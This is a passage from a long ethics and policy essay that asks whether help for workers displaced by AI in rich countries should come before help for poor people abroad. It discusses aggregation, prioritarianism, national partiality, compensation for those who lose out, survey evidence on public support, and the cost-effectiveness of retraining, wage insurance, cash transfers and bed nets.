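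Scanlon has defended the principle that people must prevent something very bad if doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Losing $30,000 a year for fifteen years is more than a moderate sacrifice for most people, which suggests that the career is relevant. But Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism*, argues that as the world is now, contractualist duties to people in need are about as demanding as utilitarian ones. If people must give up most of their income to prevent deaths, the professional can't insist on keeping her salary, and a million careers like hers would not outweigh the child. Few people accept a duty that strict, so the career probably does count, though much less than the child's life.

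This disagreement matters less when the scarce resource is money. Replacing the professional's lost pay for fifteen years would cost $450,000. At Coefficient Giving's minimum standard of one healthy year per $100, the same money would buy 4,500 healthy years, equivalent under GiveWell's weights to saving about 77 young children. As long as opportunities this cheap last, the money can help far more children than professionals, and every method in the table favours the children. A choice between one child and a million careers is more likely to come from a decision with wide effects, such as slowing the use of AI, which could protect many jobs but delay a medicine.

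Under limited aggregation, the farmer's loss counts against a ruined career, even though it might seem too small to matter. In the modest growth scenario, a ten-year delay costs his household about 60 cents a day. That passes Voorhoeve's test for relevance, because nobody thinks that a man living on less than $3 a day must give up 4 percent of his income so that an American stranger can keep an accountant's salary. The claims of the other 86 million households like his can therefore be added to his.

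### Priority, sufficiency and the difference principle

Parfit thought that people who like pairwise comparison are often responding to the fact that one person is worse off than the others. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, and a doctor can relieve either Blue or the others. Most people would relieve Blue. Now suppose that everyone faces 100 days, and the doctor can either spare Blue all of them or spare everyone, including Blue, 10. With enough people involved, most would choose to help everyone. Blue's possible gain is 100 days in both cases, so its size can't explain why the choices differ. But Blue is worse off than the others only in the first case.

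This supports prioritarianism, which Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. The farmer's claim likewise depends on how he lives, and would be just as strong if nobody in America were rich. A prioritarian would usually help him before the accountant, but would still help her if doing so did a great deal of good at very little cost.

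Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters about money is whether everyone has enough, a view called sufficientarianism. In one of his examples, there are forty units of medicine for ten people who each need five to survive. If they share it equally, each gets four units and all ten die, but giving five units each to eight of them saves those eight.

The example shows why equality can be a bad aim, but the same reasoning can lead us to neglect the very poorest. Raising someone from $2.80 a day to the $3 line costs $73 a year, while raising someone from $1.50 costs about $548. A donor who wanted as many people as possible to have enough would help seven people on $2.80 before one on $1.50. A prioritarian would give much more weight to the person on $1.50. Sufficientarians can avoid this result by giving priority to the worst off below the line, but then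 they give much the same advice about the very poor as prioritarians do.

Whether the accountant has enough depends on where the line is. If she supports a household of three on $50,000, they have about $46 per person per day before tax, which is above even the rich-country poverty line of roughly $30. Frankfurt thought a person had enough when it was reasonable to be content with no more. By that standard, she could argue that she doesn't have enough while she still has a mortgage and college fees to pay. That is a reason to help her through the first years, but a threshold that rises with people's spending would favour those who had spent the most.

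Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible, gives little help to either of them. In the United States, the worst-off group is people with much poorer prospects than an accountant, such as the cleaner in Ohio. If the economy that ended the accountant's career did as much as possible for cleaners, her loss would not be an objection to that economy under this principle.

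Rawls applied the principle within a single society, so the comparison excludes the farmer. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he rejected a global version, though he accepted a duty to help poor societies until they could run just institutions. Rawls meant the principle for large inequalities created by a society's basic institutions, as Scanlon points out, so it isn't a rule for dividing a retraining budget. A global version would put the farmer and people even poorer than him first, and philosophers disagree about whether national borders should prevent that.

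### A whole life or the present moment

Who counts as worst off also depends on how much of a life one considers. If the accountant earns the median salary for twenty-five years and $50,000 for fifteen more, she averages about $71,000 a year over the forty years, 15 percent less than if she had kept her job. Even if she never earned anything after losing it, her average would be more than $52,000. Shared among three people and adjusted for inflation, that is still over ten times what the farmer's household has.

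The child who dies at five is worse off over a whole life than either of them. A professional who dies at 52 because she lost her insurance and put off seeing a doctor also suffers a terrible loss, but she has had ten times as many years. On the lifetime view, the 22-year-old who can't start a career also takes priority over the 50-year-old who has already had half of one, if nothing else distinguishes them.

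But people can't live on income they have already spent. It would be cruel to refuse a homeless accountant a bed because she used to earn $100,000. The lifetime view is more convincing for deciding who should get long-term income support than for deciding who should get emergency help.

Most displaced professionals will have a partner, some savings or another job, and will remain far better off than the farmer by either measure. But a few will lose their homes, go without treatment for a serious illness or become suicidal, and on any plausible account they won't have "enough". Their claims are as urgent as many claims in poor countries, though money may achieve less for them. They are a reason for governments to provide shelter, health care and crisis support to anyone who needs it, rather than a payment to every displaced professional, since most of them won't need such help.

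### Known victims and statistical ones

An accountant who has just lost her job can talk to a reporter, but nobody knows which children will die of malaria next year. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. The difference suggests that professionals who lose their jobs will attract sympathy more easily, as will any single sick child whose photograph reaches donors, but it doesn't show who has the better claim.

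Some philosophers think that known victims have stronger claims. Suppose a hospital can either treat one child who will otherwise certainly die or vaccinate 10,000 children who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If we judge claims by each child's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view), the sick child has by far the strongest claim, and pairwise comparison favours treatment. If we judge by outcomes (the ex post view), treating the sick child leads to about ten deaths, while vaccinating the others leads to one. It is hard to accept that the ten matter less because we don't yet know who they are.

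The same distinction could change how we weigh a thousand careers against the sick child's life. On the highest American estimate, job loss causes about five extra deaths within a year among a thousand 50-year-old men. Before anyone knows who will die, each man has only a small additional risk, so the child's claim is much stronger than any of theirs. Afterwards, five men have died and a thousand have lost pay, and even someone who thinks lost pay could never outweigh a child's life would have to take those deaths seriously. However, both the mortality estimate and the number of these deaths that a payment could prevent are uncertain.

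However, comparing risks before anyone has lost a job or fallen ill doesn't generally favour professionals. In the invented company that dismisses five of its 900 older accountants, each has a 1 in 180 chance of losing her job that year. If malaria kills about 450,000 of Africa's roughly 190 million children under five each year, an average child's risk is about 1 in 400. When we weight each risk by GiveWell's figures, with 7.7 units for a career, the child's expected loss is nearly eight times the accountant's.

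People who don't yet know who will be unlucky can also agree to a policy that favors the greater number. Taurek imagines a coastguard captain who can rescue either many people at one end of an island or a few at the other. He thinks the captain may have a duty to save the many, because the islanders jointly own the ship and could have agreed in advance to a rule that gave each of them the best chance of rescue. That rule leads to the same choice as adding up lives. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the principles contractualists propose as alternatives to aggregation seem to be forms of aggregation themselves.

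Advance agreement can justify insurance among accountants, or malaria prevention among families who all face the disease. It works less well between accountants and farmers, because they already know that the farmer has no American salary to lose and that the accountant's children are unlikely to die of malaria. Taurek raises a similar problem about his island. If most people have always lived in the north, those in the south have no reason to think that a rule of saving the larger number gives them an equal chance.

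Taurek then imagines the islanders offering their ship to a poorer island nearby. They would probably send it first to the end where most people lived, and he doubts that this would show equal concern for everyone there. Aid agencies make the same choice when they build clinics in crowded districts, where each dollar reaches more patients. A farmer in a remote valley may wait indefinitely for a clinic, although his children are just as likely to fall ill. An agency could reserve part of its budget for remote places or choose some villages by lottery, but if clinics there reach fewer patients per dollar, more children will probably die overall.

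## Do governments and AI companies owe more to their own citizens and workers?

Institutions can have different obligations, so they could disagree about whom to help even if they all agree that a poor farmer is worse off than an accountant who loses her job. An aid agency that builds clinics in poor countries exists to help the people there. A finance ministry doesn't have that purpose, and an accountant it has taxed for twenty-five years may fairly ask why it should spend money on a farmer who never paid it anything. An AI company may have special duties to its employees, its customers or the people its products displace, while a private donor has usually promised nothing to anyone.

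### What a state owes its citizens

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends priority for citizens in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). In a line that the Mises Review quotes, he says being born in a poor country is as arbitrary as being born into a poor family in a rich one. But he thinks people owe each other a justification for arbitrary inequalities only if they live under the same coercive institutions and those institutions act in their name.

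The American government taxes the accountant and makes her obey its laws on property, contracts and dismissal, all in her name. If those laws let the owners of AI grow rich while she loses her health insurance, she can demand a justification. According to Nagel, the farmer can't demand one, because nobody asks him to accept American law as his own.

A class discussion written up in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) raised the objection that Nagel's argument seems to give people in a dictatorship a weaker case for equality than citizens of a democracy, because they have little responsibility for their country's laws. Other critics, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), doubt that coercion stops at the border. Arash Abizadeh points out that states use force to keep migrants out, and a border may harm the farmer, by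 keeping them poor, more than any domestic law harms the accountant. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that poor countries can't realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, because they would lose access to world markets.

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller gives a different reason for putting compatriots first, which is that a shared national identity is a real relationship with its own duties, somewhat like family. This fits how many people feel, and would explain why Americans might owe more to an accountant in Ohio than to one in Toronto. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin objects to an earlier statement of Miller's view. If people have national feelings, institutions should respect them, but Miller gives no reason why people should have such feelings or why they shouldn't extend them to the whole world.

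Goodin thinks duties to compatriots are duties we owe to everyone, divided up among states. When someone is drowning off a crowded beach, everyone there has a duty to help, but hundreds of rescuers would get in each other's way, so we appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient to one doctor because a doctor who knows the case does better than fifty who each spend a few minutes on it. Goodin thinks states look after their own citizens for the same reason, not because those citizens matter more.

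Goodin also observes that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own people. When he was writing, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor near Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would have barred the United States from applying that cap to Canadians. A government can ask its own citizens to bear risks for the common good, but it has less right to impose them on people who don't share in that good. This matters for AI if rich countries actively harm people abroad, though losing an export order to lawful competition wouldn't usually count as that kind of harm.

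Assigned duties work only if everyone has a protector who is able to protect them. Goodin argues that when a state is unwilling or unable to protect someone, that person becomes the responsibility of all other states, like a patient left without a doctor by a clerical error. The farmer's government may be doing its best with very little. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, calculates that average output per person is 68 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones at market exchange rates. One percent of the high-income countries' output is about one and a half times the entire output of the low-income countries.

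On Goodin's account, the American government should normally look after the accountant first, but it also shares with other rich countries a duty to the farmer that his own state can't meet. Because they share this duty, each country can wait for the others to act.

Partiality would have to be very strong to justify spending an additional dollar at home. Even if a government counted its citizens' welfare ten times as heavily as foreigners', sixty gifts of $500 to very poor people abroad would still do nearly seven times as much good as restoring one professional's lost $30,000, assuming *η* = 1. A defender of partiality could reply that a government is responsible for its own citizens, as a lifeguard is for her own beach, and that this doesn't depend on giving their welfare extra weight. That reply holds only if someone competent is looking after the people in other countries.

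### Distance and birthplace

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, affluence, and morality* (1972) while people were dying in East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to help, even if it ruins their own clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was nearby or thousands of miles away.

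This argument applies most directly to private donors. A donor hasn't taxed the accountant or made laws in her name, and nobody has given the donor responsibility for her welfare. Donors may still want to help their home town, and many people think that is permissible. But a foundation that wants to do the most good with $30,000 has little reason to prefer recipients in its own country.

Charles Beitz holds that states, too, should give borders less moral weight. Because countries depend on each other economically, he treats the world as one scheme of cooperation and concludes that principles of economic justice should cover everyone in it. Brian Barry replied that trade alone doesn't create such a scheme. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times without becoming members of one society. Beitz's argument also fits a garment worker in Dhaka better than it fits the farmer, who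 sells little and whose family eats most of what he grows.

Simon Caney imagines two societies, one rich and one very poor, that know of each other but have no contact, so his argument doesn't depend on trade. Two people, one from each society, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, but the one in the rich society has far more. It is difficult to see what entitles that person to more. This is a cosmopolitan view, which holds that living in another country doesn't weaken a person's moral claims.

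Some people think equality matters whatever institutions people share. Their critics imagine that the world has become perfectly just, and then the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is richer than the average person elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view of equality, the world is now unjust and the Atlanteans must hand over some of their diamonds. That seems odd partly because everyone else in the example is already doing fine, which isn't true of a family living on less than $3 a day.

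Nagel concedes that we owe some minimal concern to anyone threatened with starvation, severe malnutrition or early death from an easily preventable disease. He considers this a humanitarian duty, not a matter of justice. It plainly covers a child of any nationality who needs a two-dollar malaria drug, but it probably doesn't extend to the 4 percent rise in income that the farmer hopes to get from AI. The philosophical dispute about borders therefore matters much more for sharing AI's profits than for supplying clinics with basic medicine.

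### Does everyone have a claim on AI?

In a July 2026 paper, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to a share in the material gains from advanced technology. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would owe these benefits. The claim is more demanding than a right to buy AI services because people must also be in a position to gain from them, and a farmer without a phone can't use even a free chatbot.

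Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, one of which starts from human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this provision because they saw science as necessary for development. A later treaty, which the United States has never ratified, repeats the right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a modest version, in which people can claim a technology if it is necessary, or at least especially important, for securing basic goods such as food, health and education. They admit that AI isn't yet necessary for most of these, and that the argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

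Another argument, based on beneficence, is that a company should do a great deal of good when it can do so at little cost to itself. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use it for free. The belt has probably saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone. One objection is that building AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be judged relative to the good it could do, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters too.

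They also argue that the circumstances of birth are unfair. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. In their view, people who have been lucky should help correct this, and technology is one of the most powerful ways to do it. This argument sets no upper limit on what lucky people owe, but many who agree that the inequality is unfair will deny that unfairness alone obliges anyone to act.

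The best argument for favouring the accountant is that accountants contributed more to the knowledge AI is built on. AI draws on centuries of shared work, from the logic of Leibniz and Boole to publicly funded universities, and developers train their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone who contributed should get something back, and they allow that larger contributions may deserve larger returns. Accountants have written many of the manuals, textbooks and forum posts from which a model can learn accounting, while the farmer has contributed little that anyone could trace. The reply is that nobody can work out who contributed what, so it is most practical to share the benefits with everyone. That seems right as policy, but it doesn't show that the farmer has a claim as a contributor.

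The remaining argument concerns the rules of the world economy, which often favour rich countries. These rules protect rich countries' industries, for example, and let whoever controls a poor country sell its natural resources. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that people who benefit from unjust rules, or have the power to offset them, should help those who lose out. Critics may agree that the rules are unjust but argue for changing them rather than sharing AI.

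None of the five arguments is meant to prove the case alone, and they rest on different principles, so someone who rejects one can still accept another. All except the argument about knowledge tend to favour the farmer, because he is poorer, has more to gain, was less lucky in where he was born and lives under rules that rich countries mostly wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rule out an exclusive right to the benefits, but they would let inventors earn a good return. They don't say how much anyone is owed or whether everyone should get the same, so a company could accept all of this and still not know whether it owes the world 1 percent of its profits or half.

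### What companies owe

Most workers who lose their jobs to AI do not work for AI companies. If software replaces an accountant, her accounting firm owes her the notice, severance pay and pension it promised. The AI company that developed the software never employed her, so a duty to look after one's own workers gives her no claim on it, even though it probably has much more money than her firm.

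Some AI companies have made promises to people well beyond their own staff. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A plan that shares the benefits only with Americans is hard to reconcile with that promise. Managers also have duties to investors, but these limit how much a company can give away more than they determine who should get it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views of how companies come to have duties to the poor. On one, states are responsible first, and when they fail, the duty passes to others who can help. On the other, everyone has the duty directly but can choose how to fulfil it. On both views, it matters what a company can do better than anyone else. An AI developer can make its models work in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and run on a cheap phone, which no finance ministry could do nearly as well. It has no such advantage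 in running unemployment insurance for accountants. If we divide general duties as Goodin suggests, there is a good case for AI companies doing more for the farmer and the American government doing more for the accountant.

### Must the winners compensate the losers?

That division leaves out responsibility for the harm. If those who gain from AI must compensate the people it displaces, the accountant has a claim to compensation even if she is rich, and being poor isn't enough to give someone else the same claim.

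In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that separates the size of the gains from who gets them. A change is efficient by this test if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought economists could show that compensation was possible, but that whether landlords should get it was a political question.

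Suppose the accountant earned $83,680 and her firm can do the same work with software and occasional checking for $20,000 a year. The firm saves $63,680 a year. If she finds another job at $50,000, she loses $33,680 a year. The gainers could repay her in full every year and still keep $30,000, so the change passes the test. It also passes if they keep everything and she gets nothing. The test treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so we can't use it to judge whether the result is fair.

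Who gets the $63,680 depends mainly on competition. If her firm is the only one with the software, its owners keep the money. If every firm has it, they undercut each other and their clients pay lower fees. If a single AI company sells the software, it could raise the price until it took most of the saving as profit. Governments gain if they collect more tax on the new profits than they lose from taxing her salary.

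If AI follows the pattern of past innovations, consumers will eventually get most of the benefit. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. AI may turn out differently, at least for a while, because few companies can afford to build the best models. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, owners of all kinds of capital receive almost all the extra income by 2030. Those owners include pension funds, perhaps the accountant's.

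If consumers are the main winners, it would be wrong to expect AI companies to pay for everything. Millions of small businesses might each save a few hundred dollars on bookkeeping, but it would be impractical for them to compensate displaced accountants directly. Only a government can collect small gains from many people and give them to a few, though it may not do so. The United States set up a programme in 1962 to retrain and support workers who lost jobs to imports, but Congress let it lapse for new groups of workers in 2022.

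Philosophers have a stronger principle, called "beneficiary pays". Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who gain from a wrong can owe something to its victims even if they did nothing wrong themselves. For example, if a thief gives you a stolen bicycle, you should return it when you find out. But the principle applies only when there has been an injustice, and displacing someone through fair competition usually isn't one. The accountant would have a stronger case if developers had wrongly used her profession's work to train their models. Otherwise she must rely on the more modest idea that a society that gains from a change shouldn't leave a few people to bear the losses.

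The farmer may also have a claim based on harm. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries violate the rights of the global poor by imposing rules that predictably keep them in poverty. For instance, these rules let anyone who seizes power in a poor country sell its oil and borrow in its name. Critics such as Alan Patten and Mathias Risse object that calling this harm requires a baseline, and it isn't obvious how poor countries would fare under different rules. The accountant's loss is much easier to measure because we know what she earned last year.

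A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to American software has the same kind of claim to compensation as the accountant, but she is much less likely to receive it. The gains go to a client in Chicago and a developer in California, and her government can't easily tax either of them. People who think winners should compensate losers therefore have no reason to exclude workers in other countries, although the institutions that might enforce payment usually can't do so across borders.

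A donor who got rich on AI shares can give wherever need is greatest, but she may owe something to the people whose job losses contributed to her fortune.

### What people in rich countries would support

People in rich countries seem more willing to share money across borders than their governments' behaviour suggests. For *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch surveyed 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries in 2023. They described a scheme that would cap carbon emissions, sell permits to polluters and pay every adult in the world an equal share of the revenue. They told respondents that the scheme would cost the average person in their country money, and 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans still supported it.

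Fabre and colleagues tested whether people said they supported the scheme just to look generous. They asked some respondents how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones, so nobody had to reveal a view on the scheme itself. Support estimated this way was not significantly lower than when people were asked directly. Support for increasing foreign aid was more conditional. Majorities wanted assurances, for example that the money would be well spent and that other rich countries would also pay more.

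Fabre then surveyed 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries in 2025. This time 49 percent of Americans supported the climate scheme, which they learned would cost them $90 a month on average. Policies that cost most respondents nothing had much more support. Of the respondents who weren't indifferent, 81 percent accepted a 2 percent tax on billionaires' wealth.

In another question, closer to the choice between the accountant and the farmer, Fabre asked people to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, four of them at home. On average, they gave 17.5 percent to education, health care and renewable energy in low-income countries, slightly less than an equal share of 20 percent, and 26 percent to education and health care in their own country. Only 13 percent of people gave nothing abroad. Most people apparently favour their compatriots, but much less than governments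 do in their budgets.

Their reasons are closer to Singer's, or to Nagel's humanitarian duty, than to Pogge's. Most agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought rich countries had a historical responsibility to do it. When asked whose interests they consider when they vote, 45 percent chose all humans or all sentient beings, and 32 percent chose their fellow citizens.

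Proposals for sharing the gains from AI are often national. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund for the benefit of Americans. In a survey reported by TechRadar, 69 percent of American adults wanted such a transfer. Yet Americans tend to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey.

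Politicians rarely propose sharing across borders, despite its popularity. One reason is that few people think about it unprompted. When Fabre asked open questions about people's worries and wishes, they mostly wrote about money and health, and almost nobody mentioned global inequality. People also underestimated how many of their compatriots supported the climate scheme, typically by 16 percentage points. The issue could still affect elections. When respondents chose between two invented political programmes, a programme was 4 points more likely to win if it included a global tax on millionaires that sent 30 percent of its revenue to low-income countries, and 4 points less likely if it cut foreign aid.

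## Must helping one group come at the other's expense?

The accountant and the farmer could compete for money, since a dollar spent on her retraining can't also buy medicine for his children. They could also want AI to spread at different speeds, because a slowdown might save her job but make him wait longer for AI's benefits. Both conflicts are real but easy to exaggerate, because some help for displaced professionals seems to pay for itself, and poor countries could adopt AI sooner without American offices also adopting it sooner.

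### Would slowing AI down hurt the poor?

Suppose a slowdown in AI postpones both the accountant's dismissal and the farmer's gains by a year. She keeps $33,680 that she would have lost, and in the modest growth scenario his household receives about $220 less. With *η* = 1, her household of three gains about 1.5 units of welfare and his household of five loses about 0.2, so her household's gain outweighs the losses of nearly eight households like his.

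But rural sub-Saharan Africa has about 86 million such households. To make up for those households' losses, the slowdown would have to protect roughly 11 million professionals for a year, or more than 40 million with *η* = 1.5. These figures count only income and leave out poor people everywhere else.

They also assume that slowing AI in rich countries delays it by as long in poor ones. In Coefficient Giving's growth model, the farmer's wait depends on when AI transforms the leading economies and on how many years his country then takes to follow. The table uses invented dates to show how policies could change each of these.

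| Policy | AI transforms American offices | Adoption lag | AI reaches the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 |
| AI develops two years more slowly everywhere | 2032 | 10 years | 2042 |
| Rich countries delay only their own use by two years | 2032 | 8 years | 2040 |
| Poor countries adopt two years sooner | 2030 | 8 years | 2038 |
| Rich countries delay their own use and poor countries adopt sooner | 2032 | 6 years | 2038 |

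If rich countries delay only their own use, the lag shrinks but the farmer gains nothing. If poor countries also adopt sooner, both the farmer and the accountant are better off than with no change. In practice, a delay in rich countries would probably hurt the farmer, because AI companies would earn less and have less to spend on improving their models.

In the model, making machines more competitive with workers in poor countries could shorten the lag. If machines are ten times less competitive there than in a leading economy, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂ 10, or about ten years. Cheaper loans and reliable electricity could make machines only five times less competitive, which would cut the lag to about seven years without making layoffs in the leading economy happen any sooner.

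Faster AI adoption in poor countries could still affect the accountant, because accountants in Nairobi with good AI tools and reliable internet could compete for her clients. Some Kenyans would lose out too, including payroll clerks whose employers replaced them with software.

Proenca thinks it would be unwise to count on poor countries catching up quickly whatever happens, as some people who expect a lot from AI think they will. Poor countries would catch up by default only if AI's gains came mainly from ideas they can copy for free, and in the model the gains come from expensive machines. Proenca does agree that anyone confident that poor countries will catch up anyway should simply want AI to arrive sooner.

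A slowdown could also protect some workers in poorer countries, not only the rich. A call-centre worker in Manila keeps her job for as long as her client in Chicago prefers people to software. But she is better off than the farmer, and there are far fewer people like her. A slowdown would also hurt people in developing countries who would only have gained from AI.

Whether a slowdown helps both groups also depends on its design. In its *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, Anthropic (2026) suggests tax credits for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. A firm could collect the credit for its American staff while cutting its contractors in Manila. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would also support government rules to manage the pace of displacement. It says these rules would have to apply to every firm,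 because any firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

### Wage insurance and retraining

The United States used to offer wage insurance to people aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, covering up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses records on 76,500 workers to compare those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before.

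Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working during the next two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, mainly because they found work about three months sooner. The savings on unemployment benefit and the extra tax they paid more than covered the programme's cost, so a programme like that takes no money from the farmer in the long run.

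The accountant might benefit less than the people in the study, because those who just missed qualifying earned an average of only $68,630 over four years, so most were in a very different position from hers. If the government insured everyone, some people might find work sooner only by taking jobs that others would have got. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, partly because few people took part. In its last years the American programme paid at most $10,000 per person, about 2 percent of the $505,000 that the accountant loses in the original example.

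There is some political interest in reviving wage insurance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a federal program for older workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI, and Anthropic lists wage insurance among the measures worth adopting now.

Wage insurance was part of the larger Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which mainly paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefit. The Department of Labor assigned applications to investigators roughly at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used this variation to compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though by the end of the decade their annual pay was no higher than that of those who didn't. Two years of training and benefits also cost about $50,000 per worker, so Hyman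 estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year. An official evaluation in 2012 had found little benefit, but it followed people who finished their training during a deep recession.

The programme is closed to new groups of workers, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances* shows that its annual funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026. In March 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which went to committee. The old programme covered only jobs lost to trade, so an accountant whose firm replaced her with software would not have qualified.

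Other federal retraining is open to her, but researchers disagree about how well it works. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who retrained with similar people who got only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, retraining raised pay by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. If the accountant did as well, she would recover a little over a third of her lost pay.

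*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, reaches a less encouraging conclusion about the same federal programme. Using 23 million records, it finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation and that many returned to their old field. It measures exposure by how routine a job is, which may explain part of the disagreement. It also notes that some of the rise in pay after training may be the recovery that usually follows a temporary setback. A comparison with people who didn't retrain addresses that problem, so the earnings estimate is probably the better guide. But Benjamin Hyman worked on all three of the encouraging American studies, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

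### Jobs or cash?

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, thinks the government should focus on making sure people have jobs. In *On AI* (2026), he criticises plans to send every American an equal share of AI's gains. He argues that cash can't replace the purpose and social contact people get from work, and that a shortage of workers does more to raise wages because employers have to compete for staff. He also worries that equal payments would use up money that could create jobs in care, education and public services.

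Simple arithmetic illustrates the last objection. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. If a public job costs $60,000 a year, the government could employ almost 5.7 million people for the same amount. The $1,000 would replace only 3 percent of the accountant's lost pay, but a public job could give her a salary and colleagues.

Franklin Roosevelt faced a similar choice in 1933, when almost a quarter of American workers were unemployed. His aides told him that sending cheques could cost much less than public works, but he chose the jobs. Sperling cites evidence that people who joined one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. Most of them were young men, so this is weak evidence about how an accountant of 50 would fare. She may not want to become a carer, and care work in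 America typically pays around $35,000 a year, much less than the job she finds in the original example.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, is less worried about unemployment. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or looking after someone. Bruenig argues that countries already know how to support people without work, and that more productive technology makes this easier. The argument is a good answer to fears of mass destitution, but it doesn't address Sperling's concern about people who want to work and can't.

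The two approaches can also be combined. Anthropic's framework includes both income support and public investment in care and teaching. It also recommends that unemployment benefits move toward the same amount for everyone if they have to last for years, because paying people according to their past earnings becomes harder to justify. But neither a national jobs programme nor a cheque for every American helps the farmer.

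### What the same money does in poor countries

The most thorough test of giving poor people cash is the Kenyan programme run by the charity GiveDirectly, whose $1,000 payments cut infant deaths by nearly half. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages randomly assigned to receive more or less of this money. The payments equalled more than 15 percent of the local economy, large enough to show whether they harmed neighbours who got nothing, for example by pushing up prices.

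Prices hardly rose, and the neighbours gained too. People who received the money spent much of it locally, so local businesses earned more. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar raised local economic activity by $2.50. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board, as the paper discloses, but the random assignment makes bias less of a worry. A multiplier this large probably depends on businesses having spare capacity.

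Walker and colleagues also found 45 percent fewer deaths before age five. Women worked much less around the time of birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45 percent. The effect on deaths faded quickly when the money came more than three months before or after a birth, so a programme meant mainly to save children's lives should pay women during pregnancy.

Proven health programmes can save lives even more cheaply. In African trials, insecticide-treated bed nets cut deaths among young children by about a sixth, and GiveWell estimates that charities distributing them can save a life for roughly $5,000. Better internet access is harder to compare because its value depends on coverage, electricity and what people can do online. Unlike bed nets, though, it could also shorten the adoption lag. The table compares what $50,000 could buy, ignoring the cost of delivering cash and phones.

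| Use of $50,000 | People helped | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | One worker for two years | About $50,000 in extra earnings over ten years |
| Wage insurance at the old limit | At least five workers | About $18,000 each in extra earnings over four years, and the government recovers its money |
| Cash in rural Kenya | 50 households | About $125,000 in extra local economic activity |
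| Bed nets | Thousands of people | About ten lives saved |
| Basic internet phones at $40 | 1,250 people | Large or small, depending on coverage and electricity |

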